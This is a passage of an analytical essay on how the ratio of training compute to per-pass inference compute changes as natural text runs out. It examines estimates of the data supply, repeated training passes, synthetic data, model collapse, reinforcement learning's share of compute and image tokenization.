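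The paper itself concludes that, in the logarithmic case, firms are scaling up too fast, because profitable training expenditure can grow at most 4.11 times a year while actual training compute grows 5 times a year. But this seems to compare dollars with FLOP. The 4.11 is a limit on spending, and each dollar buys 1.37 times as many FLOP as the year before, so the matching limit on compute is about 5.6 times a year, slightly above actual growth.

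The formula for quality is the more serious weakness for predicting the overhang. Hao and Merrill set quality equal to the smaller of two terms, one that depends only on N and one that depends only on D. Extra text therefore does nothing for a model unless the firm also adds parameters, so the firm never has a reason to overtrain. They defend this as a simplification of Chinchilla scaling, in which text can replace parameters, but each further parameter takes more text to replace. But Sardana and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter example shows that this replacement is worth a great deal to a firm with heavy demand, and such a firm would choose a larger overhang than is optimal in the economic model.

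## What happens to the ratio when natural text runs out

A model's overhang grows with the number of tokens it is trained on, and so far most of those tokens have come from text that people wrote. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under the square-root rule, four times the compute calls for twice the text, so demand for text doubles each year while the supply grows by about 3 percent.

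A shortage of text would slow progress, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the overhang from growing. The ratio depends on how many tokens a model processes in training, not on how much it learns from them, so a developer can raise it by training on the same text again. Models can also improve while the ratio stays flat.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimates come from Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) at Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* defined high-quality text as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and web pages that readers had endorsed. It estimated the stock at 4.6 to 17 trillion words, growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. The largest training datasets already held about 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes were growing by more than 50 percent a year. At that pace, developers would use up the high-quality text before 2026. Lower-quality text would run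 out between 2030 and 2050.

The high-quality stock was 6 to 23 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, so developers did get past the limit. Those 36 trillion tokens may include repeats and other kinds of data, but it also seems likely that carefully filtered ordinary web pages were more useful than the 2022 categories implied.

The 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues), starts from the whole indexed web. To estimate its size, the researchers chose 100 words, some common and some rare, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google finds a million pages with it, the index holds about a billion pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, containing about 510 trillion tokens of raw text. This is several times as many pages as in Common Crawl, a free archive of the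 web. The researchers then lowered the token total to account for quality and raised it because developers can reuse good text, arriving at about 300 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by averaging two forecasts. One extends the past growth of training datasets, and the other uses the expected growth in compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. The average implies that a single training run will use the full stock of natural text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. That run would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

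The table converts each stock into a ceiling on the overhang, at three forward passes per training token.

| Estimate | Stock in tokens | Full use | Ceiling in human-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 6 to 23 trillion | before 2026 | 70,000 to 260,000 |
| 2022, lower-quality text | 90 trillion to 95,000 trillion | 2030 to 2050 | 1.1 million to 1.1 billion |
| 2024, indexed web after adjustment | 300 trillion (100 to 1,000 trillion) | 2026 to 2032 | 3.4 million (1.1 to 11 million) |

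The range in the last row is Epoch AI's 90 percent interval. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised the estimate since 2024.

Disclosed dataset sizes so far are compatible with the dates projected in 2024. Growth of 2.2 times a year, roughly the rate between Chinchilla and Kimi K2.5, would take the largest disclosed dataset from Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens in April 2025 to 300 trillion in late 2027. But no larger dataset than Scout's had been disclosed by February 2026.

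The ceiling of 3.4 million human-years already includes repeated passes over the same text, because the figure of 300 trillion tokens behind it includes an allowance for repetition. Multiplying the 300 trillion by the number of passes would count that repetition twice. If the allowance were a factor of four, for example, the usable text would come to only 75 trillion distinct tokens, about 15 percent of the raw web. A single pass over it would give an overhang of about 860,000 human-years, and reaching 3.4 million would take all four passes. Steinhardt's central forecast for 2030, 1.8 million human-years, would take about two.

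Private text could add to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens in total, and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold a similar amount. Demand grows so fast that using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. The estimates are also very rough. For closed platforms, they range from 140 trillion tokens when scaled up from Reddit to 3,000 trillion when scaled up from Facebook. Privacy law, poor quality and divided ownership make it unlikely that any one developer could use most of this text. Paying people to write more isn't practical either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

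### A larger model on the same text

A developer that has run out of new text can still spend a bigger budget on parameters. This doesn't change the overhang, because the parameter count, N, cancels out of the ratio. With the dataset size, D, fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the overhang stays at 3.4 million human-years however large the model becomes.

A model can still improve after natural text runs out if it is made larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the gains using DeepMind's loss formula with exponents revised by Besiroglu and colleagues. They found that larger models could deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but would need two to three orders of magnitude more compute. Progress would continue for another three to six years, slowing until it levelled off.

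The gains run out because, in the formula, adding parameters shrinks only the parameter penalty. At the compute-optimal point, the data penalty makes up a little under half of the loss that training can still remove, so even an infinitely large model would only about halve that loss. With unlimited text, a developer could get the same improvement from about 55 times the compute. The overhang would then grow sevenfold, whereas it doesn't grow at all with fixed text.

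In Hao and Merrill's economic model, quality depends on whichever is scarcer, text or parameters, so a firm that has run out of text gains nothing from training a larger model. The most profitable model size then depends on the amount of text and on training methods, but no longer on the price of compute, so cheaper chips reduce what the firm spends on training. Hao and Merrill note that the present growth in training budgets would then exceed what profit could justify.

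The two analyses disagree about whether more parameters can make up for missing text. Kim and colleagues tested this on a tiny scale by training models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, increasing model size soon stopped helping, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The cause was probably overfitting, where a model fits its training text so closely that it predicts new text less well. The usual remedy is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero throughout training. When the researchers raised it to about 30 times the standard strength for the largest models, loss fell steadily with size. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result with ordinary settings. This favours the DeepMind formula over Hao and Merrill's simplification,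 because it shows that parameters can replace some text, though only up to a limit.

### More passes over the same text

Repeating the text raises the overhang with every pass, whether or not the model learns anything from it.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much models learn from repeated text. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 passes, then tested each on text it hadn't seen. In one comparison, they trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on 44 billion tokens four times and another of the same size on 178 billion different tokens once. The model trained on repeated text had a loss only 0.5 percent higher. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four passes.

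The researchers fitted a formula in which each repeat is worth a little less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and k the number of repeats after the first pass, the training data is worth as much as this many new tokens:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−k/15))

The constant 15 comes from the fit. As k grows, D′ approaches 16U, so repeating the text can never be worth more than having 16 times as much unique text, but the overhang keeps growing with k, without limit. The table applies the formula to the 75 trillion unique tokens from the earlier example.

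| Passes | Tokens processed | Overhang in human-years | Worth in new tokens | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 trillion | 860,000 | 75 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 300 trillion | 3.4 million | 279 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 1,200 trillion | 13.7 million | 786 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 3,000 trillion | 34 million | 1,120 trillion | 8% |
| 100 | 7,500 trillion | 86 million | 1,200 trillion | 0.1% |

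Between 40 and 100 passes over the data, the overhang grows 2.5-fold, but the value of the data rises by only about 7 percent. A forecaster who looked only at the overhang would mistakenly think that scaling had continued as before.

Muennighoff and colleagues' results favour a moderately higher overhang when text is scarce. In their fit, extra parameters lose value faster than extra passes over the data, so most additional compute should go into passes. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and a budget of 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla-optimal model had the lower loss. With the same compute, the smaller model processes 37 percent more tokens, so its overhang is 37 percent larger.

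The formula predicts that loss keeps falling however many times the text is repeated. But some of the researchers' own models got worse partway through training, including those that made 44 passes, and the formula badly underestimated their final loss. Kim and colleagues also found that loss eventually rises with more passes, and they point out that the earlier team left most such runs out of the fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) proposes a correction that treats repeated tokens as fully useful but adds a penalty for overfitting. The penalty grows with each pass and rises more than proportionally with the size of the model relative to the unique text. If this is right, large models should make fewer passes than small ones.

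Kim and colleagues also found that larger models did best with fewer passes over the text. With settings tuned for each size, the best number of passes was 16 for models with 150 and 300 million parameters and 8 for those with 600 million and 1.4 billion. The larger models therefore have an overhang of 4.8 billion tokens, compared with 9.6 billion for the smaller ones, even though they perform better. Muennighoff and colleagues advise the opposite, mostly because they had a different goal. They studied how to use a limited compute budget, while Kim and colleagues assumed unlimited compute and scarce text.

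With no limit on compute, Kim and colleagues got still lower loss from an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. They estimate that very large ensembles of very large models would match the standard method with 5.17 times less text. The best ensemble they built, of five models, matched it with 3.75 times less. An ensemble has the same overhang as one of its members, because five models take five times as much compute both to train and to run.

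The calculation changes if the developer then trains a single small model, the student, on a mix of the original text and text generated by the ensemble. Kim and colleagues did this with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and a student of the same size as one of them. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage while using an eighth of the compute at inference. R as defined here counts only the final training run, so it excludes the compute used to train the eight teachers. Including that compute would add eight times the overhang of a single teacher, since the student needs no more compute to run than one teacher. If developers adopt this method because text is scarce, the ratio of total training compute to the compute for one forward pass could rise well above 3D.

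All these results come from small datasets. Muennighoff and colleagues' four-pass comparison used 44 billion unique tokens, and Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion in their main experiments. Applying the results to 75 trillion tokens means extrapolating by a factor of well over a thousand.

### Worse text, and code

A developer can also relax the filters that remove poor text. Training once on all 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web would give an overhang of 5.8 million human-years, compared with 3.4 million for the adjusted stock. Developers now discard most of the additional tokens.

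Muennighoff and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 4.2 billion parameters, each trained on 84 billion tokens. One method kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted most accurately, and went through it nearly twice. The resulting model did better on the language tasks than one trained on a single pass over unfiltered text, although both have the same overhang, 252 billion tokens, because they processed the same number of tokens. Removing near-duplicates and repeating what was left four times didn't help. The researchers recommend heavy filtering only for noisy sources.

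Muennighoff and colleagues also replaced part of the text with Python code. Scores on the language tasks held up until code made up more than half of the data, so code could double the supply. Four passes over this doubled supply give eight times as many tokens, which they expect to be about as good as eight times as much new text, and the overhang would also grow eightfold. Code adds less for today's developers than it did in 2023, since many already train on a great deal of it.

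### Overtraining when text is short

The 2024 dates assume 20 tokens per parameter, but developers who expect heavy use train smaller models on more text. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a firm that divides a fixed amount of compute between training and inference to maximize profit. Demand for its output rises with the model's quality and falls with the price. If doubling the price roughly halves demand, the firm stays close to Chinchilla scaling. If doubling the price cuts demand to a quarter, the firm trains on about five times as many tokens per parameter. If customers care even more about price and quality, it trains on around 100 times as many tokens per parameter for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

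Villalobos and colleagues consider overtraining by a factor of five reasonable for the largest models. This takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Developers would run out of text about a year earlier, at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁸, so the overhang would reach its ceiling with about an eighth of the compute.

When the text runs out, the model has about 3 trillion parameters and 100 training tokens for each. If the budget keeps growing, the developer can make the model five times larger before r falls to 20 tokens per parameter. Each forward pass then takes five times as much compute, but R doesn't change, so a shortage of text would undo overtraining without lowering the overhang.

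### Whether sparse models run out sooner

*Slowdown After 2028* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) argues that the shortage will arrive early because of mixture-of-experts models. It cites a January 2025 study which found that these models need more text than ordinary ones to make the best use of a training budget. The best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times higher when one parameter in eight is active, and about six times higher when one in 32 is. Meta had measured an optimum of about 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, so Nesov suggests 240 for a very sparse model.

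By the square-root rule, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Nesov expected to be possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens at 240 tokens per active parameter. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion. The corresponding overhangs are 4.6 million and 16 million human-years. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller run would need only about 115 trillion tokens.

The arithmetic is right, but the 240 is uncertain because it multiplies a figure that Meta measured on its own dataset by a factor from a different study, and nobody has shown that the two combine this way at such large budgets. With 20 as the starting point, the first run needs about 280 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on 400 and 484 tokens per active parameter, more than Nesov's optimum, but this doesn't settle the matter because DeepSeek and Moonshot had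 reason to overtrain and used far less compute than he has in mind.

Having less text than the optimum is also less of a problem than the phrase "data wall" in Nesov's title suggests. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a developer with half the ideal amount of text can reach the same loss with 2.4 times the parameters and 21 percent more training compute. With a quarter of the text, it takes about 12 times the parameters and three times the compute. If sparse models behave similarly, a developer with 200 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion would be only slightly affected, while one with 100 trillion would have a serious problem. So Nesov is probably right that sparse models reach the limit sooner, but the effect would be gradual.

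He thinks repeating data would partly solve the problem. Five passes over a dataset the size of Llama 4 Scout's would supply 200 trillion tokens, half of what the 2026 model needs. The later model would need about 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which he doubts would work well. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, those 1,400 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 970 trillion new ones.

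A reader replying to Nesov doubted even that, arguing that very large datasets may already repeat themselves, because twenty explanations of the same equation teach a model little more than ten. With a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the benefit of repeating might then start to fall off after a single repeat and be gone after two more. Nesov answered that scaling laws already account for new text often being unoriginal, and that repeating text exactly is worse still. The reader's idea would be easy to test by repeating datasets of increasing size, but the 2023 experiments weren't designed for that. If the reader is right, the 14 passes would still give the model an overhang of 16 million human-years, but the model would have learned very little from most of the training compute.

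## How synthetic data and reinforcement learning raise training cost per token

Developers who run short of human text can have a model write more. Writing each token takes a forward pass, so this text uses compute before any model trains on it. That extra compute can raise the overhang without adding any training tokens.

### The formula with a variable cost per token

Training takes kN FLOP for each token used, where k is 6 for text that people have already written and higher for text that a model has to generate first.

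- Training compute: C = kND
- Training overhang: R = C ÷ 2N = kD ÷ 2

With the dataset fixed, the overhang rises in proportion to k. If the budget is fixed instead, and tokens per parameter (r) stay constant, then N = D ÷ r and

- C = kD² ÷ r
- D = √(r × C ÷ k)
- R = kD ÷ 2 = ½√(k × r × C)

Setting k to 6 reproduces the earlier overhang of 3D and the square-root rule. On a fixed budget, doubling k raises the overhang by only 41 percent, because using more compute per token means training a smaller model on fewer tokens.

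### Steinhardt's example

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast took its example of synthetic data from Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They gave a 540-billion-parameter Google model questions without answers and had it write 32 chains of reasoning for each. They treated the most common final answer to each question as probably right, kept every chain that led to it and fine-tuned the model on those chains. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent.

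Steinhardt assumed that 5 of the 32 chains would be used, so each token kept takes 32 ÷ 5, or 6.4, forward passes to generate. He added 2 for the backward pass, for a total of 8.4, compared with 3 for found text. This makes k 16.8, and training takes 2.8 times as much compute per token. On a fixed budget, the overhang grows by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7, which is how he reached the 300-fold upper bound in his forecast.

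If a developer with Chinchilla's budget had made all its text this way, it could have trained a 42-billion-parameter model on 840 billion tokens, instead of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion. The overhang would have been 7 trillion tokens instead of 4.2 trillion, even though the dataset would have been 40 percent smaller.

The figure of 8.4 is slightly too low under Steinhardt's own assumptions. He counted a single forward pass for both generating a token and training on it, but the backward pass needs intermediate results that a model doesn't normally store while generating. Training therefore needs a separate forward pass, which raises the total to 9.4.

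Steinhardt's assumption that 5 chains in 32 are kept matters more, and it doesn't come from Huang and colleagues. A single answer from their model was right 56.5 percent of the time on GSM8K, and at least as many chains lead to the most common answer as to the right one, so they probably kept around half. They also put each chain into four training formats, two of which included the reasoning, so the model could learn from the same chain twice. With these figures, k was only about 8, and the fixed-budget overhang would rise by about 15 percent.

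The experiment was also tiny. Fine-tuning on each set of questions ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, with outputs of up to 256 tokens, or at most 82 million output tokens. Steinhardt extrapolated from that to whole pretraining datasets.

### Larger teachers, shared data and bookkeeping

The cost depends on who writes the text and how many models learn from it. Let g be the size of the model that writes (the teacher) relative to the one that learns, a the number of tokens generated for each one kept, and m the number of models trained on the result. If all the training data is synthetic,

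k = 6 + 2ga ÷ m

| How the developer makes the data | k | Overhang, same dataset | Overhang, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found text | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher of equal size, all text kept | 8 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Teacher of equal size, 5 chains in 32 kept | 18.8 | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |
| The same, shared by four models | 9.2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Teacher ten times larger, all text kept | 26 | 4.3 times | 2.1 times |
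| Teacher ten times larger, 5 chains in 32 kept | 134 | 22 times | 4.7 times |

The last column probably overstates the effect of large teachers, because it holds r constant. If the teacher's size is fixed, each additional token takes more compute than before, but each additional parameter doesn't. The best use of the budget then shifts towards a larger model and fewer tokens, which lowers the overhang.

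All of this assumes that generating text counts as part of training. Training compute usually means only the final run, so text generated beforehand leaves the overhang at 3D. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) follows this convention and groups synthetic data generation with experiments and other research. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Zhipu and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers.

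The narrower count is better for estimating how many copies of the model the training chips could run. A developer can generate text over many months, on older or rented chips, so the cost of that text is a poor guide to the size of the cluster that trained the model. If the text comes from a competitor's model, the competitor's chips generate it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models.

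### How much training text is synthetic

Meta used no model-written text to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At the end of that year, Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on a mixture that was 40 percent synthetic text and 15 percent rewritten web pages. Trinity Large, released in late 2025, was trained on 17 trillion tokens. More than 8 trillion synthetic tokens were generated for that run, nearly half the total if each was used once. The French company Pleias trained two very small models entirely on synthetic text, using 200 billion tokens generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

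Most of Trinity Large's synthetic text is rewritten web text, which takes little compute to produce. For Nemotron 3 Nano, also from late 2025, Nvidia used a Qwen3 model with 3 billion active parameters to rewrite web pages with five prompts, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nemotron 3 Nano itself has about 3.5 billion active parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. Writing the new text took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.4 percent of the model's training compute, and reading the original pages might double that. Even with both included, k was only about 6.3.

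Reasoning traces, worked solutions that a stronger model writes for a weaker one to imitate, take more compute per token to generate because the stronger model is larger and developers often discard wrong answers. But they make up a much smaller part of training. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Nvidia used about 10²³ FLOP for the reasoning phase of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model, and that Microsoft used under 10²⁰ FLOP for Phi-4-reasoning. Both companies relied heavily on text from other models.

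Developers rarely publish how much compute they use to generate synthetic data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, breaks down its training in chip-hours but leaves out the compute used to run translation models.

### How much synthetic text helps

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough controlled study. It trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the text came directly from Common Crawl, and a 7-billion-parameter model generated the rest by rephrasing web pages or writing new textbook chapters.

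Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Mixtures did much better. With one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30 percent.

Llama 3 teachers with 8 billion parameters wrote better training text than those with 3 billion, but teachers with 70 billion did no better, and did worse for one style of rephrasing. The students had only a billion parameters and trained on 5 billion tokens. If the result holds for larger students, the table's rows for large teachers matter little for rephrasing. Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters gets a third of its training text from an 8-billion-parameter rephraser that reads and writes equal amounts. Then k is 6.3, and the overhang on a fixed dataset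 rises by less than 6 percent.

Synthetic text could even lower the overhang for a model of a given quality. A developer who reaches its target loss with a fifth of the tokens, at nearly the same cost per token, has about a fifth of the overhang. But most developers would probably keep training to get a better model.

The speed-up is likely to be smaller for leading developers, because Kang and colleagues compared rephrased text with unfiltered web text. Rephrasing has some of the same effect as filtering, which those developers already do. Synthetic text also seemed to help less with larger models than with longer training.

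Rephrasing would only partly relieve a shortage of text. If 30 percent is the right share of rephrased text, it increases the supply by a factor of 1.4. Kang and colleagues found that a two-thirds share did about as well as one third in most comparisons. A two-thirds share would triple the supply and raise the 3.4-million-human-year ceiling to about 10 million. That estimate is generous, since the ceiling already includes an allowance for repeating text, and rephrasing is partly a form of repetition. Kang and colleagues also didn't test rephrasing when the web text itself is scarce.

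### The objection from model collapse

Some researchers expect synthetic text to damage the models that learn from it. A model's output contains fewer rare words and patterns than the text it learned from, and more of them disappear each time a new model trains on the previous one's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, called model collapse, in 2023. According to Kang and colleagues, later papers made the stronger claims that a single round of training on synthetic text can raise loss sharply and that as little as 1 percent synthetic text in the training data can do harm.

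Those later claims rest on simplified mathematical models and small experiments, such as training a 124-million-parameter model on children's stories. Kang and colleagues' own results are mixed. They saw no degradation from rephrased text, and every mixture of synthetic and web text had a lower projected limit on loss than web text alone. Textbook-style data matched the theory more closely, leading to higher loss on many kinds of text, especially when the dataset was small. The difference may be that a model rephrasing text works from a page a person wrote, while a model writing textbook-style text starts with only a few keywords.

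This answers the claim about a single round, at least for rephrased text and models of up to 3 billion parameters, but the experiment didn't test the original worry about many rounds. That worry seems more pressing now that developers use each generation of models to write text for the next. As with repeated text, developers couldn't detect collapse from the overhang.

### Reinforcement learning as data generation

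In reinforcement learning, the model generates its training data during the run, so generating that data counts as a training cost under any convention. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the process for a coding model. The software picks a programming task and has the model attempt it several times. Each attempt, or rollout, is a series of actions such as reading files and running commands. The software scores the results and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

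Reinforcement learning scores contain little information compared with the amount of text generated to obtain them. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 48 maths problems in each training step, with 16 rollouts per problem. Each rollout could contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of solution. A step could therefore generate 11 million tokens but yield only 768 scores, whereas ordinary pretraining on 11 million tokens gives the model a correct answer to learn from at every token. If all 16 rollouts for a problem succeed, or all fail, their scores are useless because no rollout is better than the others, so Khatri and colleagues drop that problem from the step.

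Even so, k is not very high. Each rollout token takes one forward pass to generate and the equivalent of three to train on, so k is 8 if the developer trains on every rollout. If the developer has to drop half of them, k is 10.

Reinforcement learning is expensive because it uses so much compute on each task. Sixteen full-length rollouts contain 229,000 tokens, and generating and training on them takes as much compute as 918,000 forward passes. Pretraining on a problem statement of 2,048 tokens, the longest that Khatri and colleagues allowed, takes as much as 6,144 forward passes. Reinforcement learning therefore uses about 150 times as much compute on the same problem, and the developer can use the problem again. Khatri and colleagues scaled up by reusing the same 53,000 problems, with new rollouts each time. Cursor, by contrast, never trained Composer 2 on the same task twice.

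*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to ordinary text by rewarding a model for predicting the next token correctly. Accuracy rose steadily with compute over 1,200 training steps. If a model made eight attempts at each prediction and wrote 100 tokens of reasoning in each, training on one token of text would take 6,400N FLOP instead of 6N, so a developer could use a very large amount of compute on a small dataset.

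### The share of training compute

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. In 2025, according to The Decoder, Epoch AI put typical reasoning phases at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs, such as xAI's Grok 3, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning compute grew about tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

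| Model | Date | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | Reinforcement learning 3.75% of pretraining |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Reinforcement learning about equal to pretraining, on a company chart |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Post-training greater than pretraining of the base model |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Additional training and reinforcement learning 85% of the total |
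| Indian-language model | October 2026 | Reinforcement learning 1.4% of recorded chip-hours |

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model. The 85 percent figure, from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, also includes further training on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. The Indian-language model used 763 of its about 53,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, and that total excludes the original pretraining of its base model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable figures for their leading models.

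Reinforcement learning's share of chip-hours overstates its share of FLOP, because chips run slowly when generating text. Denain and Wu assume that developers reach 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another. A chip may therefore perform less than half as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pretraining, or as few as a seventh.

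### Ord's argument that it scales badly

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord writes that pretraining compute grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and that developers then turned to reinforcement learning. He estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from reinforcement learning as from next-token prediction.

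Ord's evidence on scaling comes mainly from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord found a similar slope in the training curve for o3. Combining this slope with estimates of how thinking time compares with pretraining, he concluded that an improvement like those between GPT generations would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

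Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from such a low base. Going from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute raises the total by about 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning matches pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. It would also multiply the overhang by 5.5, since the model's size doesn't change. If Ord is right, the resulting model would be only slightly more capable.

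In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that the gains come largely from longer reasoning but doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's chart has few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from its horizontal axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. Better methods can change the slope a great deal. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues that Epoch AI cites, their recipe improved more than twice as fast as an older one, though these runs used far less compute than o1 or o3.

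Khatri and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. They fitted the pass rate P on unseen problems to an S-shaped curve:

P = P₀ + (A − P₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute for reinforcement learning, P₀ the pass rate at the start, A the pass rate's ceiling, C_mid the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the rise. Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the rest well, up to 100,000 chip-hours. So for a given model and set of problems, more compute eventually stops raising the pass rate. But more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model had a higher ceiling.

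Diminishing returns seem well established, though I would be wary of any exact exponent. Developers also expected the growth to slow because they would run out of chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic thought they could keep up their pace for only one or two years.

### Whether the overhang still follows dataset size

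Steinhardt's claim that the overhang is roughly proportional to dataset size holds as long as k stays constant. It held well while nearly all training was pretraining on found text, but Composer 1.5 is a clear exception. If Cursor's comparison is in FLOP, post-training more than doubled the base model's overhang without changing its pretraining data.

The claim that the overhang grows with dataset size mostly holds if rollouts count as training data. With D pretraining tokens, D′ rollout tokens, and k = 8 for the rollouts, the overhang is 3D + 4D′. This is between three and four times the number of tokens processed, or slightly higher if the developer discards many rollouts. But counting rollouts makes dataset size much less useful for forecasting, because the number of rollouts depends on the developer's budget rather than on a measurable stock of text.

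For a forecast it is easier to start from the share of compute, s, that goes to reinforcement learning. If the developer chooses the model's size and its pretraining data to suit the remaining budget, the effective k is 6 ÷ (1 − s), and

R = √(1.5 × r × C ÷ (1 − s))

When half the compute goes to reinforcement learning, the overhang is 41 percent larger than under the square-root rule, even though the pretraining dataset is 29 percent smaller. The overhang grows faster than the dataset while reinforcement learning's share of compute is rising, and at the same rate once that share levels off.

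A shortage of good tasks could limit reinforcement learning's share of training compute. To match the pretraining compute of Kimi K2.5, a developer would need about 23 trillion rollout tokens. At 229,000 tokens per problem, that is 100 million problems, or about 1,900 passes over a set of 53,000. Longer tasks reduce the number of problems needed, and coding tasks can be very long. Still, Epoch AI lists the time needed to design and collect high-quality data among the reasons OpenAI didn't give GPT-5 more post-training. Cursor now uses earlier versions of its model to set up practice environments automatically.

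Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose overhang is 348,000 human-years. If 85 percent of Composer 2.5's training FLOP came after pretraining, its overhang is 2.3 million human-years. If the 85 percent is instead a share of chip-hours, and all of it went to reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu's two utilisation ranges give central estimates of about 1.2 million and 620,000 human-years.

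## What images, video and scientific data do to the ratio

Developers who are short of text can also train on images, sound, video and scientific measurements, which exist in enormous amounts. Training on an image token takes about 6N FLOP, the same as a text token, so each image token also adds three tokens to the overhang. How far the ratio would rise depends on how many tokens each image is converted into and whether developers find those tokens worth the compute.

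### Turning pictures, sound and DNA into tokens

The simplest way to tokenize an image is to cut it into squares. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 patches. The colours in each patch become a list of numbers, which the model processes like any other token. Other tokenizers match pieces of the image to a fixed dictionary of visual patterns, so the model can score possible next pieces as it scores possible next words.

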